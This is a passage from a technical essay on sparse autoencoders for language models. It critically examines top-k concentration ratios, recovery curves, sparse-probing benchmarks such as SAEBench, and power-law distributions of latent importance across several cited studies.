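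The ranking is also specific to these prompts. On eight names that were not in the training data, none of the ten most selective latents was dominant. Three other latents were dominant instead, one of which fired most strongly for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate.

### What happens to the language model's output

A latent can account for much of the variance but have little effect on the model's answer, so Munigety also removed the name latents from the vector and let GPT-2 finish the computation. He measured the margin between the correct name's score and the other name's score. Removing a single latent lowered this margin by about 0.7, from about 3.8, on prompts where its name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Removing all fifteen lowered the average margin from 3.71 to 3.33, and GPT-2 still chose the correct name on 98.4% of prompts, down from 100%.

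Munigety attributes this to redundancy in the network, which is plausible. But the same caution applies as with the 31%, because removing fifteen name latents takes away about one that was strongly active on any given prompt. Accuracy was already 98.4% after removing one latent, and it stayed there after removing three, five, ten and fifteen.

The most selective latents did not have the largest effects either. The latent for Sid fired 321 times as strongly when Sid was the answer as when he was the other person, and removing it lowered the margin by 0.34. The latent for Jane had a ratio of only 19, but removing it lowered the margin by 1.16. Across ten latents, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56, which is suggestive at best with so few points. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the latents still fired almost as strongly, but the average effect of removing one fell from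 0.89 to 0.42. How strongly a latent fires is therefore an unreliable guide to how much it influences the output, even on the same task.

Removing latents shows whether the model can do without them. Finding out whether the strongest latents are enough requires replacing the original vector with the partial reconstruction and measuring how well the model predicts text. Gao and colleagues comment on this test only for values of $m$ well above $k$, where the language model's loss worsened less than the reconstruction error did.

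They found that among autoencoders of different sizes with the same L0, reconstruction error and language-model loss followed a clean power law, so one could predict the loss from the error. This relation could fail when they changed the number of latents at test time. A curve of explained variance therefore can't be converted into a curve of language-model loss, even if the conversion works well for complete codes.

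A concentration ratio for the loss would also need a sensible floor. A common choice is the loss after setting the whole vector to zero, which damages the model so badly that nearly any reconstruction looks good by comparison. By this standard, OpenAI's 16-million-latent autoencoder recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's performance, yet the loss with its reconstruction in place was about what a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power would reach. With this floor, the ratio for even a handful of latents could be close to 1. The loss with only the decoder bias in place ($m=0$ on the recovery curve) would be a stricter floor.

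### Five kinds of autoencoder cut to the same number

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, compare several designs after truncating all of them to the same number of latents. They needed this test because their own autoencoder has a memory. Each latent keeps a state $h$, which it updates at every token $t$ from its new activation $a$:

$$h^{(t)} = \lambda\,h^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda)\,a^{(t)} .$$

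The decoder takes the state as input instead of the activation. Training learns a separate $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for each latent, and a value near 1 makes the state fade slowly. About 22 latents receive a new activation on a typical token, but around 500 have a state above zero. A good reconstruction might therefore come simply from summing more terms.

Luo and colleagues trained the autoencoders on vectors from Pythia-160M and Google's Gemma-2-2B, using ordinary text from the Pile, a large public collection. Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents and allowed about 20 new activations per token. The comparison includes BatchTopK and two variants of it. Matryoshka trains a small dictionary nested inside the full one, and Temporal encourages one group of latents to stay similar across neighbouring tokens. The remaining design, TFA, combines a sparse code for whatever is new with a code predicted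 from earlier tokens, which has thousands of non-zero entries.

These are the explained variances with the $m$ largest entries per token, followed by the concentration ratio at $m=20$:

| Autoencoder | $m=20$ | $m=40$ | $m=80$ | $m=320$ | All | Ratio at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | | | | |
| BatchTopK | 0.929 | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.931 | 1.00 |
| Matryoshka | 0.907 | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.910 | 1.00 |
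| Temporal | 0.922 | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.924 | 1.00 |
| TFA | 0.238 | 0.309 | 0.415 | 0.703 | 0.913 | 0.26 |
| Persistent | 0.921 | 0.931 | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.99 |
| **Gemma-2-2B** | | | | | | |
| BatchTopK | 0.717 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.98 |
| Matryoshka | 0.694 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.98 |
| Temporal | 0.681 | 0.702 | 0.702 | 0.702 | 0.702 | 0.97 |
| TFA | 0.294 | 0.319 | 0.340 | 0.369 | 0.623 | 0.47 |
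| Persistent | 0.689 | 0.718 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.95 |

The ratios near 1 for BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Temporal are almost no evidence of how concentrated their reconstruction is. These autoencoders activate 19 to 20 latents on average, so keeping only the 20 strongest removes latents only on tokens that activate more than 20. Measurements below 20 would be informative, but the comparison doesn't include any.

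The persistent autoencoder is a better test, because 20 entries are only about 4% of its non-zero entries, yet they supply 99% of the full explained variance on Pythia and 95% on Gemma. Counting non-zero entries therefore greatly overstates how many matter in this code, and the update rule suggests why. If a latent with $\lambda = 0.05$ fires once with an activation of 10, its state is 9.5 on that token, 0.48 on the next and 0.02 on the one after. All three count as non-zero, but the last is negligible. Luo and colleagues likewise describe most of the entries as small leftovers.

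They conclude that their autoencoder reconstructs as well as standard ones with the same number of entries. This is a fair conclusion for Pythia. On Gemma, their autoencoder explains 0.689 with 20 entries, which is within the range of the standard ones but below BatchTopK's 0.717. It comes close to BatchTopK only when allowed 40 entries.

TFA's code is diffuse. On Gemma, going from the 20 largest entries to the 320 largest raises explained variance by less than 0.08, and the other 3,400 or so add a further 0.25. Someone who inspected only the 20 largest entries would miss most of the reconstruction on Pythia and about half on Gemma. Luo and colleagues ranked TFA's entries by the size of their contribution, because its predicted code can contain negative entries and its directions differ in length. This ranking could account for a small part of the contrast.

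### Truncating an autoencoder or training a new one

Cutting a trained autoencoder to $m$ latents is different from training a new one with $k=m$. The trained autoencoder's directions and activations were learned for a sum of $k$ terms, and the remaining latents are not adjusted to make up for those removed. Training with $k=m$ can find directions that work well in a sum of $m$ terms.

Suppose the inputs always contain $d_1 + d_2$, the two directions are at right angles, and the decoder bias is zero. An autoencoder with $k=2$ can learn both directions, and keeping only one of its latents then recovers half of the input's squared length. An autoencoder with $k=1$ can learn the single direction halfway between them and reconstruct the input perfectly. It needs fewer terms, but if $d_1$ and $d_2$ stand for separate concepts, it has merged them.

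More generally, a TopK autoencoder with $k=m$ could have the same weights as the truncated one, so the best such autoencoder can't have a larger error than truncation gives, although training may fail to find it. For the same reason, the explained variance of a newly trained autoencoder shouldn't be the numerator of a concentration ratio. It measures how well sums of a few latents can fit the data, whereas the recovery curve shows how the reconstruction from one particular code is spread across its latents.

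An intermediate method keeps the top $m$ latents and recomputes their activations. In the earlier example of two latents with a cosine of 0.8, either one alone explained 72% of the variance. Raising its activation from 1 to 1.8, the best value for a single latent, increases this to 90%. Gao and colleagues found that recomputing the activations of codes with no latents removed noticeably improved both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions, even for TopK. When latents have been removed, the improvement probably depends on how strongly their directions overlap with the remaining ones.

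For practical use, the OpenAI team recommended training several autoencoders, because they found that a code designed to work for every $m$ reconstructed somewhat worse than an autoencoder trained for the specific number. A single autoencoder would be more convenient, since nobody knows in advance which number of latents is easiest to interpret, and one could choose it after training. The recommendation concerns reconstruction quality and doesn't count against using truncation as a measurement.

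ReLU autoencoders are sometimes an exception. Gao and colleagues found that training with a low L1 penalty and dropping the weaker latents at test time sometimes gave a better reconstruction than training with a higher penalty to a similar L0. A likely reason is that the higher penalty shrinks activations more. This is consistent with the argument about the best autoencoder for $m$ latents, because training with a higher L1 penalty doesn't minimize the error at a given $m$.

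The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 autoencoders gives an idea of the curve one obtains by training anew for each $k$. For $n$ latents, the normalized error is

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50\,+\,0.26\ln k\,-\,0.017\ln n\,-\,0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32\,-\,0.085\ln k} .$$

With about a million latents ($n = 2^{20}$), the error is roughly 0.47 for $k=8$, 0.36 for $k=32$ and 0.28 for $k=128$, which corresponds to explained variance of 0.53, 0.64 and 0.72. Each fourfold increase in $k$ removes a little under a quarter of the remaining error. The formula's second term does not depend on $n$, so a larger dictionary cannot remove it. Gao and colleagues suggest that the vectors may contain structure or noise that sparse sums fit poorly. They also note that the formula holds only when $k$ is small compared with the dimension of the vector.

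Experiments outside language show the same flattening. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) trained separate autoencoders at several values of $k$ on vectors that summarize satellite observations of places on Earth. Raising the average number of active latents from 16 to 185 increased the explained variance from 0.87 to 0.95 on the Copernicus-FM vectors and from 0.65 to 0.87 on the OlmoEarth vectors. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) uses $k=16$ for a model of neutrino events, because $k=8$ lost fidelity and $k=32$ improved the reconstruction only marginally.

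The autoencoders in such a series can differ in more than the number of latents they add together. On AlphaEarth, Google's collection of 64-dimensional vectors for 10-metre pixels, 75% of the latents in Benson and colleagues' Matryoshka autoencoder never fired at $k=32$, compared with 15% for BatchTopK. A latent in the $k=8$ autoencoder may have no counterpart in the $k=32$ one, so the series can't show which latents one would lose by reading fewer of them.

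### How much comes from selection alone

A sum of a few terms can fit a vector well simply because the terms are chosen after seeing the vector. Benson and colleagues measured this effect with principal components, which are orthogonal and involve no sparse training. The first 16 components, used for every pixel, explained 70% of the variance of AlphaEarth. Keeping the 16 largest coefficients separately for each pixel raised this to 88%. A BatchTopK autoencoder with about 16 active latents reached 97%. About two thirds of the autoencoder's advantage over the fixed components came from selecting terms for each pixel, and the rest came from learning a larger dictionary.

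All 64 principal components together rebuild an AlphaEarth vector exactly, so the explained variance equals both the concentration ratio and the energy share. The explained variance was 0.75 with the 8 largest coefficients, 0.88 with 16 and 0.98 with 32. Recomputing the kept coefficients after dropping the others would change nothing, because the components are orthogonal. Keeping the 8, 16 or 32 largest coefficients in the original 64 coordinates gave 0.48, 0.71 and 0.92, so the curve depends heavily on the directions used to represent the vector.

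As a stricter control, Benson and colleagues gave an autoencoder 1,024 random decoder directions, froze them and trained only the encoder. With 16 active latents, it left 22% of the variance of AlphaEarth unexplained, compared with 2.7% for the fully trained autoencoder. On Tessera, a collection of 128-dimensional vectors, the figures were 47% and 8.4%. Learning the directions greatly reduces the error, but even random ones explain more of AlphaEarth's variance than the first 16 principal components do.

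Sixteen terms are a lot for a vector with 64 dimensions. On OlmoEarth's vectors, which have 768 dimensions like GPT-2 small's, a frozen decoder with 4,096 random directions explained only 15% of the variance with 16 active latents, while the trained autoencoder explained 65%. With about 185 active latents, roughly a quarter of the dimension, the frozen decoder reached 60% and the trained one 87%. A report that ten or twenty latents recover most of a vector should therefore also give the vector's dimension and, ideally, the result for random directions.

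For the GPT-2 name task, random directions would probably do badly, because most would miss the few dimensions in which the prompts differ. Principal components selected separately for each prompt would be a more demanding comparison. Munigety's curve includes neither control, so it is unclear how much of the 84% from ten latents comes from the learned dictionary and how much from the simplicity of the prompts.

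In Benson and colleagues' experiments, training made the clearest difference to reconstruction. On AlphaEarth, it had little effect on the share of latents that matched at most one of 20 groups of land-surface concepts, such as water or cropland. That share was 88% in a trained Matryoshka autoencoder and 89% with the frozen random decoder.

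## What does the top-k to full ratio show when the test is a concept probe?

A latent can contribute very little to a reconstruction and still indicate whether a text is in French. To find such latents, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's internal numbers. In sparse probing, the probe reads only a few latents. The concentration ratio for probe accuracy is this probe's accuracy divided by the accuracy of one that reads all the latents. Unlike the ratio for explained variance, it doesn't measure how much of the reconstruction the few latents carry, and a value of 0.8 is far easier to reach.

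### How SAEBench tests a concept

SAEBench, the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, takes its concepts from five datasets: biographies labelled by profession, Amazon reviews by product category and sentiment, documents by language, GitHub code by programming language, and news articles by topic. Each concept becomes a yes-or-no question, such as whether a biography describes a doctor. The 35 questions each have 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts.

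For each text, the benchmark encodes the activation vectors of the first 128 tokens and averages each latent's activation over them. It then selects the $m$ latents whose average activation differs most between the "yes" texts and the "no" texts, with $m$ equal to 1, 2 or 5. A logistic regression learns to answer the question from those latents alone, and the score is its accuracy on the test texts. In the full version, the classifier uses every latent.

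Because of the averaging, the full classifier's input has many more active latents than the code of one token. If 32 latents are active per token, a text of 128 tokens can activate up to 4,096 different ones. The ratio at $m=1$ may therefore compare a classifier that uses one latent with one that uses thousands.

The selection also favours latents with large activations. Suppose one latent averages 0.3 on every French text and 0 on all others. Another averages 3 on French texts and 2 on the rest, but varies so much from text to text that the two groups overlap. The benchmark picks the second latent because its difference is 1 rather than 0.3. The first would classify every text correctly, and fitting a separate classifier to each latent, as Gao and colleagues did, would find it. Karvonen and colleagues use the difference in averages because it takes little compute and did about as well as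 more complex methods in earlier work by Gurnee and colleagues.

### Three ratios from AdaptiveK

In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) turned these accuracies into three ratios. Their autoencoder is a TopK design that uses more latents for complicated texts. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini rate passages from 0 to 10 on vocabulary, syntax, density of ideas and similar qualities, then trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the activation vector of the passage's last token. An S-shaped curve converts the predicted rating into a value of $k$ between 20 and 320. On test passages for Gemma-2-2B, $k$ ranged from 96 to 291 and averaged 214, and the autoencoder explained 74% of the variance.

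Let $A(m)$ be the accuracy with the $m$ selected latents and $A(\text{all})$ the accuracy with all of them. Let $B(m)$ and $B(\text{all})$ be the same for classifiers that read entries of the language model's activation vector instead of latents. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Yao and colleagues report:

| Ratio | Formula | AdaptiveK | Compared with other designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | $A(\text{all})/B(\text{all})$ | about 0.997 | Matryoshka slightly above 1 |
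| Relative concentration | $A(m)/B(m)$ | above 1 for $m=1$, 2 and 5 | just below Matryoshka |
| Information concentration efficiency | $A(m)/A(\text{all})$ | about 0.82 for $m=1$ | above most of them |

They conclude that AdaptiveK keeps nearly all of the model's information and has a "highly organized internal representation", with most of the information in very few latents. They write that the most relevant latent captures about 82% of the autoencoder's "complete representation".

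The comparison with other designs rests on very little training. Yao and colleagues used 250,000 activation vectors, one from the last token of each passage, which is enough for about 122 steps at 2,048 vectors per step. Karvonen and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 500 million tokens, 2,000 times as many, and when they tested autoencoders during training, many of their metrics had reached most of their final value by 50 million. Yao and colleagues compared AdaptiveK directly with the 500-million-token autoencoders only in a test of absorption, a fault in which a specific latent activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. For sparse probing, they trained the competing designs on the same 250,000 vectors, but after so little training, a design may lead simply because it learns faster.

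The three ratios also add little to $A(m)$ and $A(\text{all})$ when comparing autoencoders, because $B(m)$ and $B(\text{all})$ depend only on the language model and the tasks and are the same for every autoencoder. When computed from average accuracies, retention ranks autoencoders in the same order as $A(\text{all})$, and relative concentration ranks them in the same order as $A(m)$. The third ratio divides one of these accuracies by the other.

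A relative concentration above 1 is easy to reach because single entries of an activation vector are usually polysemantic. Karvonen and colleagues found that every autoencoder they tested clearly beat classifiers restricted to a few entries, which reached an accuracy of only 0.65 at this layer. A value above 1 also doesn't mean that the language model spreads the concept over many directions, since the classifier behind $B(\text{all})$ computes one weighted sum of the entries and so reads the activation vector along a single direction. The ratio compares how close the best latent comes to a useful direction with how close the best entry happens to come.

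Retention is useful mainly as a check on the concentration ratio. A classifier with 16,384 latents as inputs and only 4,000 training texts can overfit, which would lower $A(\text{all})$ and raise the concentration ratio, much as a poor full reconstruction raises the ratio for explained variance. AdaptiveK's retention of 0.997 suggests that overfitting does not explain its concentration ratio of 0.82.

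### A shuffled decoder gets the same score

The probe never uses the decoder, so the 82% figure is not a share of a reconstruction. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) demonstrated this with an autoencoder from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models. He shuffled the decoder directions among the latents, so each latent kept its activation but added another latent's direction to the output. With five latents, probe accuracy was 0.858 before the shuffle and 0.857 after it.

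The shuffle did damage the output. The autoencoder's score on RAVEL, another test in SAEBench, fell from 0.697 to 0.290. RAVEL uses the decoder to change one fact in the language model, such as which country Paris is in, while leaving related facts alone. But the shuffle can't change a classifier's accuracy, whether it reads a few latents or all of them, because its inputs are the same before and after. An autoencoder with a useless reconstruction can therefore have the same concentration ratio for probe accuracy as a good one.

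Conversely, a latent can have a perfect probe score while contributing almost nothing to the sum. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 on every token of French text and 0 elsewhere, the squared activations on each token add up to 100, and no other latent's mean activation differs between French and other text. The latent's energy share is then 1% on French tokens. A classifier that uses only this latent is always right, so the concentration ratio for accuracy is 1.

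In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, ReLU autoencoders with an L0 above 200 had the best one-latent accuracy among autoencoders with about 65,000 latents, even though ReLU autoencoders as a group were the worst at preserving the language model's predictions. Measuring how much of AdaptiveK's reconstruction comes from its strongest latents would require its recovery curve.

### Subtracting chance

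Accuracy doesn't start from zero. If half of the texts are "yes" texts, a classifier that has learned nothing is right half the time. Suppose one latent gives an accuracy of 0.80 and the full code gives 0.95. The raw ratio is 0.84, but a useless latent would already have had a ratio of 0.53. Subtracting the accuracy $A_0$ of an uninformed guess from both numbers gives

$$C_{\text{acc}}(m) = \frac{A(m) - A_0}{A(\text{all}) - A_0} = \frac{0.80-0.50}{0.95-0.50} \approx 0.67 .$$

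The same correction lowers AdaptiveK's 0.82 considerably. If its full code had an accuracy of 0.95, one latent would reach 0.78, and the corrected ratio would be 0.62. With a full accuracy of 0.90, the corrected ratio would be about 0.60. In both cases, one latent would still account for more than half of the classifier's accuracy above chance, which is substantial for a code with over 200 active latents per token.

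The floor can be higher than 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues only require that at least 20% of the texts in a task be "yes" texts. At exactly 20%, a classifier that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 0.80. If one latent scored 0.80 and the full code 0.95, the raw ratio would again be 0.84, but the corrected ratio would be zero. The average floor over the 35 tasks is probably no higher than about 0.65, because classifiers restricted to a few entries of the activation vector score about that. Since the floor can differ between tasks, one should subtract it separately for each task.

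Another solution is to replace accuracy with AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen "yes" text higher than a randomly chosen "no" text. An uninformed classifier has an AUROC of 0.5 however many "yes" texts there are, so one still has to subtract a baseline, but it is the same for every task.

Chance is also a lenient standard, because the benchmark selects the best latents from thousands, and a few of 16,384 random directions will separate the two groups of texts fairly well by luck. Chanin replaced the Gemma Scope autoencoder's weights with random ones and set a threshold that kept its L0 the same, about 125. With five latents, the randomized autoencoder still had an accuracy of 0.744, compared with 0.858 for the trained one. If the floor on these tasks is 0.5, random directions achieve about two thirds of the trained autoencoder's advantage over chance.

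Training still adds 0.114 to accuracy in this test, well outside the variation between runs. However, Chanin also cites Korznikov and co-workers, who found that autoencoders with random features matched trained ones on sparse probing. The results may differ because the two teams built their random baselines differently. Any claim that training has organised the latents should be reported alongside the accuracy of a random autoencoder with the same $m$ and L0.

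### Concepts that people chose

The labelled concepts are a small sample of what the network represents, chosen because labels were available, so a high ratio on them may not mean that the latents as a whole are well organised. The 35 tasks use at most 35 of AdaptiveK's 16,384 latents (about 0.2%) with $m=1$, and at most about 1% with $m=5$. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that tests based on labels examine only a fraction of each autoencoder's latents.

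A human concept may also combine several of the network's features. Chanin gives the example of "is the letter L", which a model might represent with one feature for the capital and another for the lowercase letter. A perfect autoencoder would have a separate latent for each. On a balanced test in which half of the "yes" examples are capitals, the latent for capitals would detect half of the "yes" examples with no false positives, giving an accuracy of 0.75. The two latents together would reach 1. The concentration ratio at $m=1$ would therefore be 0.75, or 0.50 after subtracting chance from both accuracies. An autoencoder that merged the two features into one latent would have a ratio of 1, although it would have lost a distinction that the network makes.

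Chanin tested how well probe accuracy tracks the quality of the learned directions by using artificial data, where the true directions are known. The data contained 16,384 features, some of them arranged in hierarchies. He trained 35 autoencoders of five designs, each with 4,096 latents, and measured how closely their decoder directions matched the true ones. He then constructed sparse-probing tasks about single features and about combinations of two or three, and calculated rank correlations between accuracy and the quality of the match:

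| Task | $m=1$ | $m=4$ | $m=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature that the autoencoder should have learned | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| A combination of such features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| One feature too rare for the autoencoder to learn | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

These results give some support to Yao and colleagues' reading. Autoencoders whose few best latents classify well tend to have directions closer to the true ones, and the correlation is weak for features they lacked the capacity to learn. For combined features, sixteen latents are a good guide where one is poor, as the example of the letter L would suggest.

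The correlations are for accuracy itself, though, not for its ratio to full accuracy. The ratio also fails to separate good dictionaries from mediocre ones when a few latents already give almost perfect accuracy, because it is then close to 1 for both. With $m=16$, nearly every trained autoencoder had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, even though the average cosine between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

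How much the choice of concepts matters is visible in Chanin's measurements of four public autoencoders. He tested each on two sets of tasks, the original one in SAEBench and a later addition called sae-probes, which has 113 tasks and is based on work by Kantamneni and co-workers. Dividing the accuracy with one latent by the accuracy with five gives a simple measure of concentration:

| Autoencoder | Original tasks, $m=1$ and $m=5$ | Ratio | sae-probes, $m=1$ and $m=5$ | Ratio |
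|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 latents | 0.756, 0.871 | 0.87 | 0.763, 0.806 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 latents | 0.722, 0.852 | 0.85 | 0.763, 0.800 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 small, 32,000 latents | 0.700, 0.822 | 0.85 | 0.690, 0.724 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32,000 latents | 0.782, 0.869 | 0.90 | 0.742, 0.785 | 0.95 |

For every autoencoder, changing the tasks changes the ratio by 0.05 to 0.10. On sae-probes, the four autoencoders have nearly the same ratio, even though they come from three different language models. The concepts may not account for the whole difference between the two task sets, because sae-probes also fits its classifier differently, tuning the regularization by cross-validation. A ratio of 0.95 may also just mean that more latents hardly help on these tasks, where five latents reach an accuracy of only about 0.8.

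### Preserving information without concentrating it

Yao and colleagues present high retention and high concentration as parts of the same good organisation. But an experiment in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) suggests that helping linear readouts survive compression better does not improve concentration. The "decoder" in the title means any linear readout that someone might fit to the activation vectors, not the autoencoder's own decoder.

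Two reconstructions with the same squared error can differ in which quantities a linear readout can still recover from them. Deshpande therefore added a term to the training loss. For a batch of activation vectors $X$ and their reconstructions $\hat{X}$, it compares the predictions of two ridge regressions (linear regressions with a penalty on large weights), one fitted to $X$ and one to $\hat{X}$. The matrix

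$$K_X = X(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top$$

converts any list of $n$ target values into the predictions of the regression fitted to $X$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The added term is an estimate of the squared difference between $K_X$ and $K_{\hat{X}}$, relative to the size of $K_X$. Training doesn't need any labelled concepts, because random targets suffice to estimate it.

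On GPT-2 small, the new term reduced this difference by 10.6 to 11.4% in three pairs of training runs, with no loss in reconstruction quality. Deshpande then ran a pilot on Pythia-160M to see whether labelled concepts had also become easier to read from a few latents. He compared two BatchTopK autoencoders, one trained with the new term and one without, each with 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 32. Their reconstruction errors differed by only 0.3%. He tested both on 113 tasks, grouped into 60 families of related concepts, with ten random seeds for the probes.

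The autoencoder with the new term did no better than the other when probes used one, two or five latents. With five, its average AUROC was 0.0039 lower (95% interval 0.0012 to 0.0069 lower). It was lower for all ten probe seeds, but higher for 29 of the 60 families. Classifiers that read the full codes or the full reconstructions performed almost equally well on both autoencoders, so any change in the concentration ratio must have been tiny and, if anything, downward.

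A loss of 0.004 has no practical importance, and Deshpande limits the conclusion to this one pair of autoencoders. Still, the experiment is evidence against assuming that when linear readouts can recover more from a code, the code also holds each concept in fewer latents. The new term does not reward using fewer latents, since a readout works just as well when its information is spread over a hundred latents as when it is in one.

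### How large a difference has to be

Differences between autoencoders on these tests are often smaller than the noise. Chanin ran SAEBench five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. With one latent, accuracy averaged 0.722, with a standard deviation of 0.009. For 95% confidence that two autoencoders differ, their single-run scores must be about 3.93 standard deviations apart, rather than the usual 2.77, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. That is a difference of 0.035 for one latent and 0.012 for five.

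When the full accuracy is 0.95, a difference of 0.035 in accuracy changes the raw concentration ratio by about 0.04, or by about 0.08 if a chance level of 0.5 is first subtracted from both accuracies. Noise in the full accuracy would add a little more. The required difference varies between autoencoders, and with one latent it was only about 0.016 in accuracy for the Gemma Scope autoencoder with 16,000 latents. Even so, a single run of the benchmark may not be enough to support Yao and colleagues' ranking of AdaptiveK "marginally below" Matryoshka on relative concentration.

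Repeating the test on one autoencoder doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants, which differed only in the number of nested dictionaries, three times each. On the original tasks with one latent, a different variant scored highest for each of the three training seeds. Deshpande's result comes from a single pair of autoencoders, so another pair could easily reverse a difference of 0.004.

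The larger set of tasks, sae-probes, was more reliable. For the autoencoder with 65,000 latents, it could detect differences as small as 0.004 with one latent and 0.008 with five, and it detected small but real differences between the Matryoshka variants. Chanin attributes this to the greater number of datasets and the cross-validated classifier. He also found that one-latent and ten-latent accuracy on the original tasks ranked the variants in partly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.4. For autoencoders this similar, which one looks more concentrated can depend on $m$.

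## How unequally is the work shared across the whole dictionary?

Recovery curves and energy shares describe how an autoencoder divides the work on a single input, which can differ from how it divides the work over a whole dataset. Suppose autoencoder C has 1,000 latents and activates exactly one on each input, always with the same strength, and that every latent fires equally often. The top latent has 100% of the energy on every input, yet the Gini coefficient of the firing rates over the dataset is 0. Autoencoder D also has 1,000 latents, but the same ten fire equally strongly on every input. Its top latent has only 10% of the energy on any input, but the Gini coefficient is 0.99 because only 1% of the latents ever fire.

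Someone reading labels token by token would need only one label per token with C, but would have to learn 1,000 labels to cover the dataset. With D, they would need all ten labels for every token, but those ten cover the whole dataset. Dictionary-wide concentration therefore matters most when deciding how many latents to store, label or check.

### Importance falls roughly as a power of rank

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this concentration in three TopK autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. These had about 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 latents, with $k$ equal to 64, 128 and 256, so $k$ was always the same fraction of the dictionary. On 100,000 new tokens, they computed each latent's energy (its mean squared activation) and its firing rate. They then sorted the latents and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each quantity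 against the logarithm of rank. A straight line on such a plot is a power law:

$$\text{importance} \propto \text{rank}^{-a} .$$

The exponent $a$ was between 1.03 and 1.27 for energy and between 1.00 and 1.20 for firing rate, and was slightly lower in larger dictionaries. A latent ten times further down the energy ranking therefore has 5 to 9% as much energy. If an exponent of 1.03 held exactly over 65,536 latents, the top quarter would have about 90% of the total energy.

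The fit is rough, with an $R^2$ of 0.74 to 0.86 for energy and 0.87 to 0.89 for firing rate. The least important latents fall well below the line, so the exponent describes the middle of the ranking better than its end. The pattern appears at all three dictionary sizes, which Peter and Søgaard consider strong evidence for a general law, but three dictionaries for one language model are a small sample.

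Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, found much the same curve in the firing rates of latents in autoencoders released by Gao and colleagues. A Zipf curve, here a power law with a small shift in rank, fitted the rates with an $R^2$ of 0.982. The exponent for GPT-2's activation vectors was about 1.0. Here too, latents beyond about rank 20,000 fired less often than the curve predicts. Ayonrinde suggests this happens because latents that fire rarely receive few training updates, become less useful and then fire even less.

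### Pruning a dictionary against training a nested one

If a few latents have most of the energy, one might be able to delete the rest. Peter and Søgaard tried this by sorting the latents of a trained autoencoder and keeping only the first $G$. This pruning keeps the same $G$ latents for every input, unlike the truncation to $m$ latents in earlier sections. They also reduced $k$, the number of active latents, in proportion, so cutting the dictionary from 65,536 latents to 16,384 reduced $k$ from 256 to 64. The extra error after pruning therefore comes from having fewer active latents per input as well as a smaller dictionary.

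At every size, ranking latents by energy gave a better reconstruction than ranking them by firing rate. This is unsurprising, since energy and reconstruction error are both squared quantities, and firing rate ignores how strongly a latent fires.

Peter and Søgaard compared pruning with Matryoshka autoencoders, whose training loss adds up the errors of several nested dictionaries:

$$\sum_{G} c_G\,\|x - \hat{x}_{1:G}\|^2, \qquad G \in \{2^{14},\,2^{15},\,2^{16}\} .$$

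Here $\hat{x}_{1:G}$ is the reconstruction from the first $G$ latents and $c_G$ is a weight. The first 16,384 latents have to reconstruct the vector both on their own and with the others, so training puts the most useful directions first.

The nested (Matryoshka) dictionaries reconstructed better than the pruned ones at every size. They also did better on language-model loss and preserved the distances between activation vectors more accurately. With the full dictionary, Matryoshka and ordinary TopK autoencoders performed almost equally well.

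Pruning did well against training a small autoencoder from scratch. An autoencoder with 65,536 latents, cut to its best 16,384, outperformed one trained with 16,384. But one cut from 32,768 latents did better than both, even when only 10,000 remained. Peter and Søgaard attribute this to feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. For example, a small dictionary might have one latent for French text where a large one has separate latents for French recipes, news and poetry. Pruning might then keep only the latent for news. A latent's rank therefore depends partly on how finely the dictionary divides its concept.

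On interpretability, the order was reversed, and ordinary TopK latents scored better than Matryoshka latents. Peter and Søgaard gave Llama 3.1 70B a written explanation of each latent and asked it to predict the latent's activations on new text. Its predictions correlated better with the true activations for TopK latents. In a second test, the model judged whether highlighted tokens activated the latent, and Matryoshka was slightly worse again. They conclude that pruned autoencoders are more interpretable than nested ones.

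However, they never scored the pruned dictionaries. Pruning leaves each remaining latent unchanged, as they argue, but the average over the remaining latents can differ from the average over all of them. In their Matryoshka autoencoder, the mean correlation rose from 0.57 at the outermost level to 0.74 at the innermost. A fair test would compare the 16,384 latents that survive pruning with the innermost 16,384 of the Matryoshka autoencoder.

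### How unequal use can be, and what equality costs

Chaudhry and colleagues report much less inequality with a different training loss. Their method is an adaptive elastic net, which replaces the TopK rule with two penalties:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_i w_i z_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i z_i^2 .$$

The weight $w_i$ depends on how active latent $i$ has recently been. They compared this method with TopK on layer 3 of Pythia 70M, using 4,096 latents and three random seeds. These are the averages at an L0 of about 128:

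| Measure | TopK | Adaptive elastic net |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.904 | 0.854 |
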